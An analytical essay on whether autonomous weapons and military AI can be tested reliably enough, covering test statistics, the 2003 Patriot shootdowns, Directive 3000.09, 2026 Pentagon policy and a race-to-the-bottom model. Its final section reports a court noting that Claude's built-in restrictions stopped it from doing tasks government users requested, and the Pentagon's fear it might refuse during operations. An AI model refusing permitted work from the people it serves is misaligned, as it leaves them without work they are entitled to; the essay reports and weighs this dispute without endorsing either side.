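Lindsay went into more detail in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, where he asked whether war meets eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had identified as favourable to machine learning.

| Condition that favours machine learning | Lindsay's assessment of war |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs | Rarely true, because so many factors interact |
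| Large digital sets of examples exist | Exercises supply some, but every war has unique features |
| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals are ambiguous, disputed and changing |
| The task needs no long reasoning or common sense | Most command decisions need wide background knowledge |
| Nobody needs an explanation of the decision | Commanders must justify decisions, sometimes in court |
| People can tolerate errors | Often true, but not in a hostage rescue |
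| The task changes slowly | Change is constant, and AI may speed it up |
| The task needs no dexterity or mobility | War is physically demanding, and equipment keeps breaking |

War looks especially unsuited to automation because Lindsay assesses it as a whole. Phalanx, the automatic gun on warships, has a much more suitable task. It uses a radar track to determine whether to fire, the crew soon knows whether it hit, and the task requires no common sense about politics. Planning an invasion meets hardly any of the conditions for automation. Lindsay accepts that people should judge automation task by task, and he expects it to work best where routines are stable, as in personnel, medicine, supply and intelligence analysis.

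Reliability depends most on the task changing slowly. A bank's software can keep reading handwritten cheques for years because customers want it to succeed, whereas an enemy wants a targeting system to fail and has a reason to change the task whenever the system succeeds.

### When the battlefield differs from the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. In its mildest form, familiar conditions occur in different proportions. For example, there may be more smoke than there was on the test range. Testers can allow for this kind of shift.

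Unfamiliar conditions are harder to allow for. If *w* is the share of use in untested conditions and *r* is the success rate in tested ones, overall reliability lies between (1 − *w*)*r* and (1 − *w*)*r* + *w*. If *r* is 98 percent and 30 percent of a battle takes place in untested conditions, reliability could be anywhere from about 69 to 99 percent. More tests in the conditions already tested would hardly narrow this range.

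The meaning of familiar data can also change. A model may learn from thousands of photographs that a certain truck carries rockets. If the enemy moves the rockets to other vehicles and gives the trucks to hospitals, every picture will look familiar, but the model's answer will be wrong. Training it on more of the old photographs could make the problem worse.

One example came from the US Air Force in 2021. Developers had trained an experimental program to detect a single surface-to-surface missile using data from a sensor at a slanting angle. When testers had it look for several missiles using data from a different sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Major General Daniel Simpson, quoted in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

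Simpson was more worried that the program had reported 90 percent confidence in its answers. An officer who saw 100 such answers would expect about 10 mistakes and get about 75. The common precaution of having people check any answer below, say, 80 percent confidence might have caught few of these mistakes, because the program reported high confidence even when it was wrong.

The test is good evidence that accuracy can collapse without warning, but it is not evidence of how often this happens, because Simpson gave approximate figures for only one experimental program. The testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles together, so his account does not show which change caused the collapse. He blamed the training data, which did not suit the new task.

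Collecting the right kind of training data is difficult. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that models become brittle when most of their examples come from one viewpoint. Although makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, the Pentagon cannot photograph a Chinese missile launcher from every side. Developers can generate artificial pictures, but they have to guess what the launcher looks like from the missing angles.

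A system could avoid some of these errors if it recognised that conditions had changed and requested human help. David Danks, a philosopher who studies trust in machines, says in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that researchers are very good at making systems reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at making systems that recognise which context they are in. Even a weapon that recognised the change could not request help without a radio link.

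### How many tests would be enough

A weapon that has never failed in a test may still fail in use. If it fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the failure rate that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time, so it is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

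After 100 trials without a failure, testers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 clean trials, and one failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. Even a weapon with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

Those 3,000 trials cover one set of conditions. Eight factors could easily matter to a weapon that finds its own targets: terrain, weather, light, type of target, camouflage, viewing angle, jamming and the presence of civilians. If each has five levels, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. Testing each combination 3,000 times would take almost 1.2 billion trials, or about 37 years of continuous testing at one trial a second.

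A sensible engineer would not test every combination, because most probably resemble one another and many failures depend on only one or two factors, such as fog, or fog together with camouflage. Eight factors at five levels give 700 possible pairs of levels, and each trial covers 28 of them. A well-designed programme could test every pair 3,000 times in 75,000 trials, which is far too many for an expensive missile but perhaps not for a cheap drone. It could still miss a fault that appears only when three factors coincide.

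Testers can draw 3,000 missions at random from those they expect the weapon to fly. If all of them succeed, the failure rate across such missions is probably below 0.1 percent. But if the weapon always fails under a rare combination of conditions that occurs once in 10,000 missions, there is a 74 percent chance that the test never includes it. Civilian users of a similar system could accept such a fault because it would seldom matter. In a war, an enemy who discovers the fault will try to create those conditions as often as possible.

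This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and the weapon does not change. Flying the same drone past the same three trucks 3,000 times on a sunny afternoon would meet the required number of trials, but they would not be independent. A software update can also introduce a new fault, so testers cannot simply carry over the earlier results.

Large programs almost certainly contain some faults when they enter service. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines of code in the F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably minor. Testing can miss faults even when the conditions that trigger them are foreseeable. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computer systems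 shut down because of a software fault that no test had revealed.

### Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot system shows how much a weapon's record can vary from one task to another. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success.

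Patriot batteries also fired at friendly aircraft. On March 24, 2003, one shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. Scharre writes that the battery misidentified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves failed too. The operator had to approve each shot, and accepted the machine's identification.

Two days later a battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, according to SpaceNews. In all, three airmen died. The board also lists an incident in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy one.

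The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were about one per 20,500 sorties, a rate that most test programmes would probably miss. By the 3/*n* rule, showing beforehand that the rate was lower than this would have taken more than 60,000 trials without a mistaken shootdown. Yet the batteries fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements were mistakes.

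The difference comes from the number of friendly flights, which outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq by more than 4,000 to one. The board wrote that Patriot's mostly automatic procedures, and training that taught operators to trust the software, would have suited a heavy missile attack. It recommended giving operators more control. It also found that communications were poor and that a battery could be "very much alone", so its crew often could not ask others what they saw.

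Better testing might not have prevented the deaths, because tests had already shown problems. The identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation.

The Patriot case is weaker evidence about modern AI than about the conditions of combat. A person approved the shot at the Tornado, and at least some of the faults lay in communications and procedure. Patriot's good record against missiles also shows that an extremely urgent task can still suit automation. The failure occurred when the same battery had to recognise friendly aircraft under conditions its designers had not prioritised.

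### Can soldiers trust a weapon they cannot predict?

Soldiers have to decide whether to rely on a weapon before they know how it will perform that day. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that a truly autonomous weapon cannot earn the kind of trust soldiers normally place in equipment. They call this "thin" trust in a presentation, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. A soldier has thin trust in a rifle because she knows what it will do.

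A soldier needs "thick" trust in another soldier. Training cannot cover every situation, so she has to understand his reasons well enough to expect him to act sensibly in a new one. Roff and Danks consider weapons that can recognise and respond to new contexts and make plans beyond their immediate goal. Such a weapon is useful because it will do things that nobody specified, but this makes it too unpredictable for "thin" trust, which depends on predictable behaviour. It also lacks the human beliefs and desires on which thick trust depends. Roff and Danks conclude that, for weapons of the near future, more autonomy leads to less trust.

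They may be asking for too much predictability. Almost anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even though nobody can foresee its every move. Likewise, a soldier may not need to know which route a drone will take if she can be sure that it will stay inside its area and not attack her own side. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out that combat dogs can be highly reliable even though they are opaque to their users.

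This is a good objection, but people learn to trust a dog by watching it over a long time. Roff and Danks suggest something similar for weapons. Each weapon could have a specialist handler and train with its whole unit, and armed forces could change how they develop and buy weapons so that everyone understands them. Frequent software updates would make this harder. A dog does not change completely overnight, but a handler who has spent a year with one version of a weapon's software may have to start learning again after an update.

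Distrust can also cause problems. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot in earlier DARPA experiments who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. If he was wrong, he lost a useful tool. Armed forces need soldiers to trust systems about as much as the evidence justifies, but that evidence is hardest to collect for the conditions that matter most.

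### Ten plans in eight seconds

In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force tested planning software in Las Vegas during the second exercise in a series called DASH. Six company teams and one Air Force team built tools to help officers choose a weapon and an aircraft for a given target. The software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while human crews took about 16 minutes to produce 3.

Some of the machine's options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who helped lead the series, told The War Zone that software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to account for such details. But he thought a person would still have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

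The time an officer needs for that check determines how much the software helps. An officer who reviews all 10 options in the crews' 16 minutes has about 96 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, reviewing all 10 takes half an hour. The software still saves time if the officer can stop at the first good option, and it may suggest something the crews would never have considered.

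A separate test described by Air & Space Forces Magazine better shows how people and AI can complement each other. In a search for targets, the AI alone was right 44 percent of the time and people alone about 85 percent. When the AI showed people where to look, they were right more than 95 percent of the time, and the work took about one hour instead of more than five. The AI helped by narrowing the search, while people made the identification. A weapon out of radio contact would have to rely on the AI alone.

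### Making the task smaller

The most practical reply to the reliability argument is to use autonomous weapons only in settings that people can describe and test. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that reliability depends on the users as well as the conditions. For example, a trained marine will keep a rifle working in a desert longer than a novice will. On this view, commanders should ask whether a particular team can rely on a particular weapon for a particular job.

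In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings gives the example of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit a building with an accuracy of about a metre. It compares the scene below with stored maps, without using machine learning, and she writes that it does this much better than a pilot. The target stays in one place and planners have days or weeks to study it, but only a small percentage of targets are like this. The missile will also hit the wrong building just as accurately if people give it the wrong coordinates.

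The open sea may allow more autonomy because it has no streets, trees or apartment buildings, and large warships look different from most other vessels. If only three factors mattered there, each with three levels, 81,000 trials would cover each of the 27 combinations 3,000 times. But in a busy strait, fishing boats, ferries and neutral merchant ships create many of the same difficulties as on land. An enemy that knows the weapon works best on the open ocean will try to fight elsewhere.

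A predictable weapon can still be a bad choice for a particular area. Anti-radiation missiles generally fly towards the strongest source of radio waves in their search area, and most cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. *Reliability Standards* blames the commander who uses one near civilian transmitters, because the missile is doing what its makers said it would. That is fair if the commander knows what is in the area, but a commander who has lost contact with it may not.

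Small, well-understood tasks are an exception to the claim that reliability is hardest where armed forces most want automation. But this exception is of little help when a force wants one weapon to handle whatever it encounters.

### Simulation and repair during a war

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. At one a second, 75,000 trials take less than a day. Programmers can simulate more missiles than the enemy owns, or put a flight of friendly aircraft in the middle of an attack, without risking anyone's life.

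But a simulated enemy has only the weapons and tricks that its programmers have thought of. Parnas had the same concern about unknown targets. If there is a 5 percent chance that the simulator omits something that would make the weapon fail, even a billion simulated runs without a failure barely reduce that chance. Simulation is therefore much better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. A test programme should use it to decide which conditions to try with real equipment.

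During a war, engineers can fix problems that nobody simulated. Ukrainian firms retrain their drones' software as Russia changes its camouflage, which supports Parnas's view that software becomes reliable through changes made in the field. Engineers have time to make these changes in a long war, but they would not during a nuclear attack.

Retraining works only if developers can keep up with the enemy. If an enemy changes its disguises every eight weeks and developers need two weeks to collect pictures, retrain a model and deliver it, the model is out of date for a quarter of the time. If the enemy changes them every three weeks, the model is out of date for two thirds of the time. Careful testing lengthens the delay, so developers must choose between an old model whose weaknesses they know and a new one they have barely tested.

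Combat data also has gaps. A drone that loses its link and attacks a bus may send back no video, so the developers never learn about the mistake. The next set of training data may then consist mostly of successes by drones that stayed in contact. An army can still improve its drones by trial and error at the front, where most failures waste only a cheap drone, but a system that defends a city against nuclear missiles has to work the first time it is used.

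### Models that know more

Since 2023, developers have trained models on much wider collections of text and images, which weakens one of the older objections. In 2019 Cummings used pictures of a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine to show that an image model could recognise vehicles in normal positions but fail when they were in unusual ones. A model trained on more varied pictures will probably handle an overturned bus better. Newer language models are also far better at long reasoning than those available when Lindsay wrote about the eight conditions.

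More general models can improve the data people use. The US military's lists of places it should not strike can be out of date. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that newer information is often in videos, social media posts and reports by aid workers, which are too numerous to check by hand. Software could pick out the relevant items for people to check before a strike.

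More capable systems still need testing, and can need more of it. A detector that sorts vehicles into ten types can give only ten answers, while a model that writes a plan of attack can give a practically unlimited number. Scharre recognised in 2016 that a more sophisticated system can handle more situations, but that people find it harder to predict what it will do in any one of them. Wider training also cannot include an enemy's secret decoys before the enemy uses them.

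Engineers can limit the damage by keeping such a model away from essential controls. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes a design in which an aircraft's flight systems are separate from its language models and complex autonomy. A bad answer from the language model then need not crash the aircraft, but the separation gives less protection if the model chooses the target.

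### Compared with people

People make mistakes too, so perfect reliability is the wrong standard. In 1994 American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. One controller on a radar plane had let the helicopters into the area, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same plane did not know this. Cummings cites an investigation that found 130 human errors behind the accident.

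She argues that autonomous weapons should have to perform significantly better than people in similar circumstances. If they ever do, she thinks armed forces will be obliged to use them. In Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’*, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, similarly says he would let AI decide whom to kill once it did so better than a person, but only if the Air Force could be confident that it did.

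Testing can be easier when a weapon is judged against human crews. If crews attack the wrong target 1 percent of the time in some situation, a weapon needs about 300 trials without an error, rather than 3,000, to show that it is probably better. Researchers must also measure the crews' error rate in the same conditions, which takes time. The fairest comparison is usually with people aided by good software, since they are the ones the weapon would replace.

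Average error rates do not show the danger that identical weapons could all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 crews each have an independent 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. They will make about 10 mistakes a day, and the chance that they all make one on the same day is effectively zero. If 1,000 drones replace them and share a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of being triggered each day, then on most days none of them makes a mistake, but about once in 100 days all 1,000 attack the wrong targets. The average is still 10 mistakes a day. A government might reasonably prefer the crews, even if the drones had a somewhat lower average.

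### What recent wars have changed

Armed forces now use AI routinely in combat. Automated final guidance for drones has become a normal part of the war in Ukraine, and the Maven system reportedly suggested hundreds of targets in the war with Iran. Lindsay's joke that war "at machine speed" was ten years away and always would be already looks too dismissive. He expected the most promising uses to be in dull work such as administration and supply, but he also included intelligence analysis, so Maven's role is less surprising than the drones' use of automated guidance.

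War has also supplied more data and clearer feedback for narrow tasks than he expected. Ukraine counted more than 800,000 drone hits on video in 2025. A video of a drone approaching a tank and then hitting or missing it is close to the labelled example that machine learning needs. He also suggested that armed conflict was more likely to break out where AI would not work well. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are evidence against this, although AI has worked much better in some parts of them than in others.

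Lindsay's condition about slow change has held up better, since Ukrainian developers have to keep retraining their models. People also still do much of the work behind each drone strike, and drones have not made the war in Ukraine quick or decisive. Lindsay's doubts about data remain relevant to Iran, where investigators reportedly linked the strike on the Minab school to outdated records.

These wars have provided much less evidence about weapons that choose their own targets after losing contact with their operators. Russia's V2U may be such a weapon, but there is no public data on how often it chooses correctly or what it hits when it chooses wrongly.

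## Whether competition leads states to field unreliable weapons

A government that doubts a new weapon can test it for longer, or cancel it and buy something else. Competition leads governments to field unreliable weapons only if it makes both options seem too risky.

### A rule for fielding

Let *V* be the gain if a weapon works, *L* the loss if it fails, and *D* the loss from waiting while a rival moves. If the weapon works with probability *p*, fielding it is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and waiting is worth −*D*. Fielding is therefore better if *p* is above (*L* − *D*)/(*V* + *L*).

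Suppose *V* is 10 and *L* is 20. If waiting does no harm, a state should field the weapon only if it is at least 67 percent likely to work. If the harm from waiting is 10, that threshold falls to 33 percent, and if the harm is 20, it falls to zero.

That last result looks doubtful, because it implies that a state should field a weapon that will almost certainly fail. The rule rests on the assumption that even a failed weapon spares the state the loss from waiting. If failure instead leaves the state as exposed to its rival as waiting would, the loss from failure is *L* + *D*, and the threshold becomes *L*/(*V* + *L* + *D*).

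| Loss from waiting | Threshold if a failed weapon still prevents that loss | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 67% | 67% |
| **10** | 33% | 50% |
| **20** | 0% | 40% |

The middle column can make sense in peacetime, because a weapon may deter a rival who does not know how badly it works. The right-hand column is more realistic in a war, since a drone swarm that attacks the wrong ships leaves its owner still facing the enemy's swarm. Rivalry lowers the threshold in both columns, but much less in the right-hand one.

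Rivalry can also make tests less valuable. Suppose a weapon is 70 percent likely to work, and a test would show for certain whether it does. Three times in ten, the test stops the state from fielding a dud. If the dud would still have prevented the loss from waiting, *D*, the state saves only *L* − *D* each time, where *L* is the loss from fielding a dud. With *L* at 20, the test is worth 6 with no rival, 3 if *D* is 10, and nothing if *D* is 20. If the dud would not have prevented the loss from waiting, the test is worth 6 in all three cases, minus whatever the state loses during the test.

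Fielding an unreliable weapon can be sensible when the weapon is cheap. If a Ukrainian unit tries new guidance software on a $500 drone and the drone misses, the unit usually loses only the drone, whereas soldiers may die if the unit waits. *L* is then smaller than *D*, and almost anything that might work is worth trying. The argument about competition is more worrying for weapons whose failures kill the wrong people or start a fight.

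Governments can also follow the rule correctly but field a weapon too early because they put the wrong numbers into it. A government that ignores harm to foreign civilians might set *L* at 10 instead of 20. If the loss from waiting is also 10, the threshold in the middle column falls from 33 percent to zero. Another government might believe a manufacturer who puts the chance of success at 50 percent when it is 25.

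### A race in which caution costs time

The rule treats *D* as fixed, but in a race *D* depends on how much the rivals hurry, and each of them is watching its own rivals too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that all make this choice at once. Their model was of a race to build the first very powerful AI, not weapons, but they thought it could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

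Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

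When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *se*, because the rival's project would also have succeeded with probability *s*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The loss is the added risk in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where no team gains by changing its safety level alone. If this formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

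With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for this case and a few others, all with *μ* = 1.

| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
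| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Disaster becomes less likely as capability matters more relative to haste. If *μ* rises to 2, so that capability matters more than haste, two hostile teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's choose full safety.

Surprisingly, the model suggests that two armed forces may both hurry if they show each other how advanced their weapons are. A team that knows it is weak makes up for this by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has little room for caution. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The model does not cover what happens if the two forces show each other how carefully they test, which could well have the opposite effect.

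Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins everything, that a disaster is equally bad for all, and that each team knows how much risk it is taking. Military competition differs on all three points. A state whose rival fields a drone first can copy it or find a defence, and a faulty drone mostly harms whoever is nearby. Programme managers rarely know how much risk they have accepted by skipping a test. The model is still useful because it shows how governments could cut corners without being reckless. Its teams do so even though they would all prefer a safe success to a disaster.

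### Why commanders might refuse a bad weapon

Soldiers have good reason to reject unreliable weapons, because they have to work near them. A weapon that kills soldiers on its own side or fails to follow commands can also lose a battle, so a state that fields one should be at a disadvantage against its rivals. Scharre accepts much of this in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, writing that armed forces want systems they can trust and control, and that they often accept bulkier or less convenient equipment because it is more robust.

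A state facing a strong rival may still cancel a weapon that performs poorly. In 1985 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after disappointing tests. The Army wanted the gun to counter Soviet helicopters and had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

But armed forces also tolerate many accidents. From 2006 to 2020, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Commanders who accept that some people will die in training may also accept a useful weapon that sometimes fails.

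The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development and killed 30 service members. Under pressure to keep to a schedule, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow condition that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people. The programme manager admitted that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could.

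The Osprey shows that a military will skip important tests, but competition with another state hardly explains why, since no rival was about to field a similar aircraft. The deadline was about money. After the crashes, the Pentagon eventually grounded the aircraft, changed it and put it into regular service only in 2007. Failures can therefore lead a military to fix a weapon, though it may do so only after people have died.

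Slow procurement does not prevent states from fielding unreliable weapons either. The F-35 took about 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, called this "acquisition malpractice".

Commanders have the most reason to stop using an unreliable weapon when they see its failures and suffer from them. An air defence battery that shoots down a friendly jet causes an outcry. But if a drone loses its link and kills a farmer in another country, there may not even be a report, so its commander has less reason to stop using it.

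### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, sets rules for how much evidence an autonomous weapon needs. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

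Most autonomous weapons need two approvals from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must check that the design limits the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that realistic tests are planned. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research, and the three officials must check the test results and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

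Several kinds of weapon don't need these approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised defences that protect bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking objects, not people
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

The first exemption does not cover a drone that goes out to attack any tank it finds, because under the directive a general class of targets, such as one model of tank, does not count as a group that an operator has selected. Such a drone therefore needs approval. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so software like Maven, which proposes targets for people to attack, probably falls outside it.

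The required standard of testing rises with the possible consequences of a mistaken attack, so in the fielding rule a larger *L* requires a higher *p*. The directive does not give a number, and it says that minimising failures does not mean never attacking. It also allows for *D*, because the deputy secretary of defense can waive both approvals in cases of "urgent military need".

A weapon also needs new approvals if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule is sensible because old test results stop applying after such changes, but an armed force that retrains its software every few weeks would find it hard to follow.

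Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, nobody outside the Pentagon knew of a weapon that had gone through a review. In January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. If the reviews were so demanding that nobody applied, they may have discouraged good weapons as well as bad ones. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version made the process easier to follow without adding major new limits.

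The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but no version newer than the 2023 one seems to have become public by early December. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about changes, so legislators may learn of them before the public does.

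### The January 2026 strategy on the risk of delay

Hegseth signed an AI strategy on January 9, 2026, that comes close to setting a general value for *D*. In it, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, instructs its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users intend.

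This is a claim that *D* is larger than *L*, but the strategy gives no estimate of either. The strategy also covers very different systems. One of its projects gives AI models to three million civilian and military staff, mostly for ordinary work, where a bad answer usually wastes an hour of somebody's time. Another develops AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Speed may well matter more than accuracy in the first project, but that doesn't mean it does in the second.

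The strategy also calls for a "wartime approach to blockers". Officials must eliminate blockers to data sharing, testing, certification, contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean removing obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, but the words "other policies that inhibit" suggest that tests are themselves among the obstacles.

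A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The approvals in Directive 3000.09 come mostly from policy rather than statute, so the board might claim the power to waive them, although the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary. Hegseth said in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the department now treats barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks".

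The strategy's goal is to have the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them. If a particular use needed 3,000 trials, testers would have to run 100 a day. They could do this in a simulator, but not in exercises with real aircraft and an opposing force.

Later orders apply the same reasoning to particular weapons. In a memo on defences against drones, signed on September 28, 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and lawyers should finish weapons reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim approvals before the paperwork is complete.

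The policy is easy to defend for this kind of weapon, because a base without drone defences may lose aircraft or people tomorrow, and many of these systems only jam a drone's radio. But the policy also favours approval, because officials must justify a refusal at once and may hear nothing more about an approval unless something goes wrong.

The plans for the new Autonomous Warfare Command also put dates first. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of November 30 keeps the October 2027 target and sets a deadline of January 7 for choosing the first permanent commander. The other milestones she lists concern guidance, career fields and legal powers, and none is a standard of reliability. The omission is notable only because the team planning the headquarters is also designing a process for buying weapons,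 which emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review.

### A smaller testing office

Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. Under the directive, the office helps set testing standards for autonomous weapons, approves test plans for major programmes and decides what data the services must collect after fielding.

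In a memo of May 28, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. The office previously had about 94 staff, according to press reports. Hegseth wrote that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

The services carry out most tests themselves, so the cuts did not end operational testing. But with half as many people, the office must follow fewer programmes or spend about half as much time on each. The contractors had also supplied much of its technical expertise. A service that wants its drone approved now faces less independent scrutiny, while spending on drones is growing.

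The cuts make it easier for an unreliable weapon to enter service, but they are weak evidence that military competition leads states to field such weapons. They came nearly a year before the administration's largest request for autonomous weapons, and the stated reason was efficiency, not competition with China.

There is also no public proof that the United States has fielded an unreliable autonomous weapon because of this haste. So far, changes to the rules have been more visible than changes to the weapons. Just Security found no reports that American forces have deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg, in the story carried by NDTV, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

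### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The January strategy also required officials to add the words "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services within 180 days. The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude, but the company would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After months of talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which excluded its products from military contracts.

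Anthropic said AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. Hegseth and Donald Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, an accusation it rejected, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon also made an argument about reliability, saying it feared that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument on September 25, when it upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he also noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from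 doing tasks that government users requested.

Anthropic worried about a weapon that attacks the wrong people, and the Pentagon worried about one that does not fire when it should. Both failures are forms of unreliability, and a safeguard against the first can cause the second. The court decided that the law allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier whose product might not do what the military asked, and it did not need to decide whether Claude could choose targets well enough.

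Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She argued that, by the ruling's logic, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, welcomed the decision and said that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

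Anthropic lost in Washington after winning in California, where on August 27 federal judge Rita Lin struck down a parallel designation under another law and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. After the Washington loss, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including review by the full appeals court.

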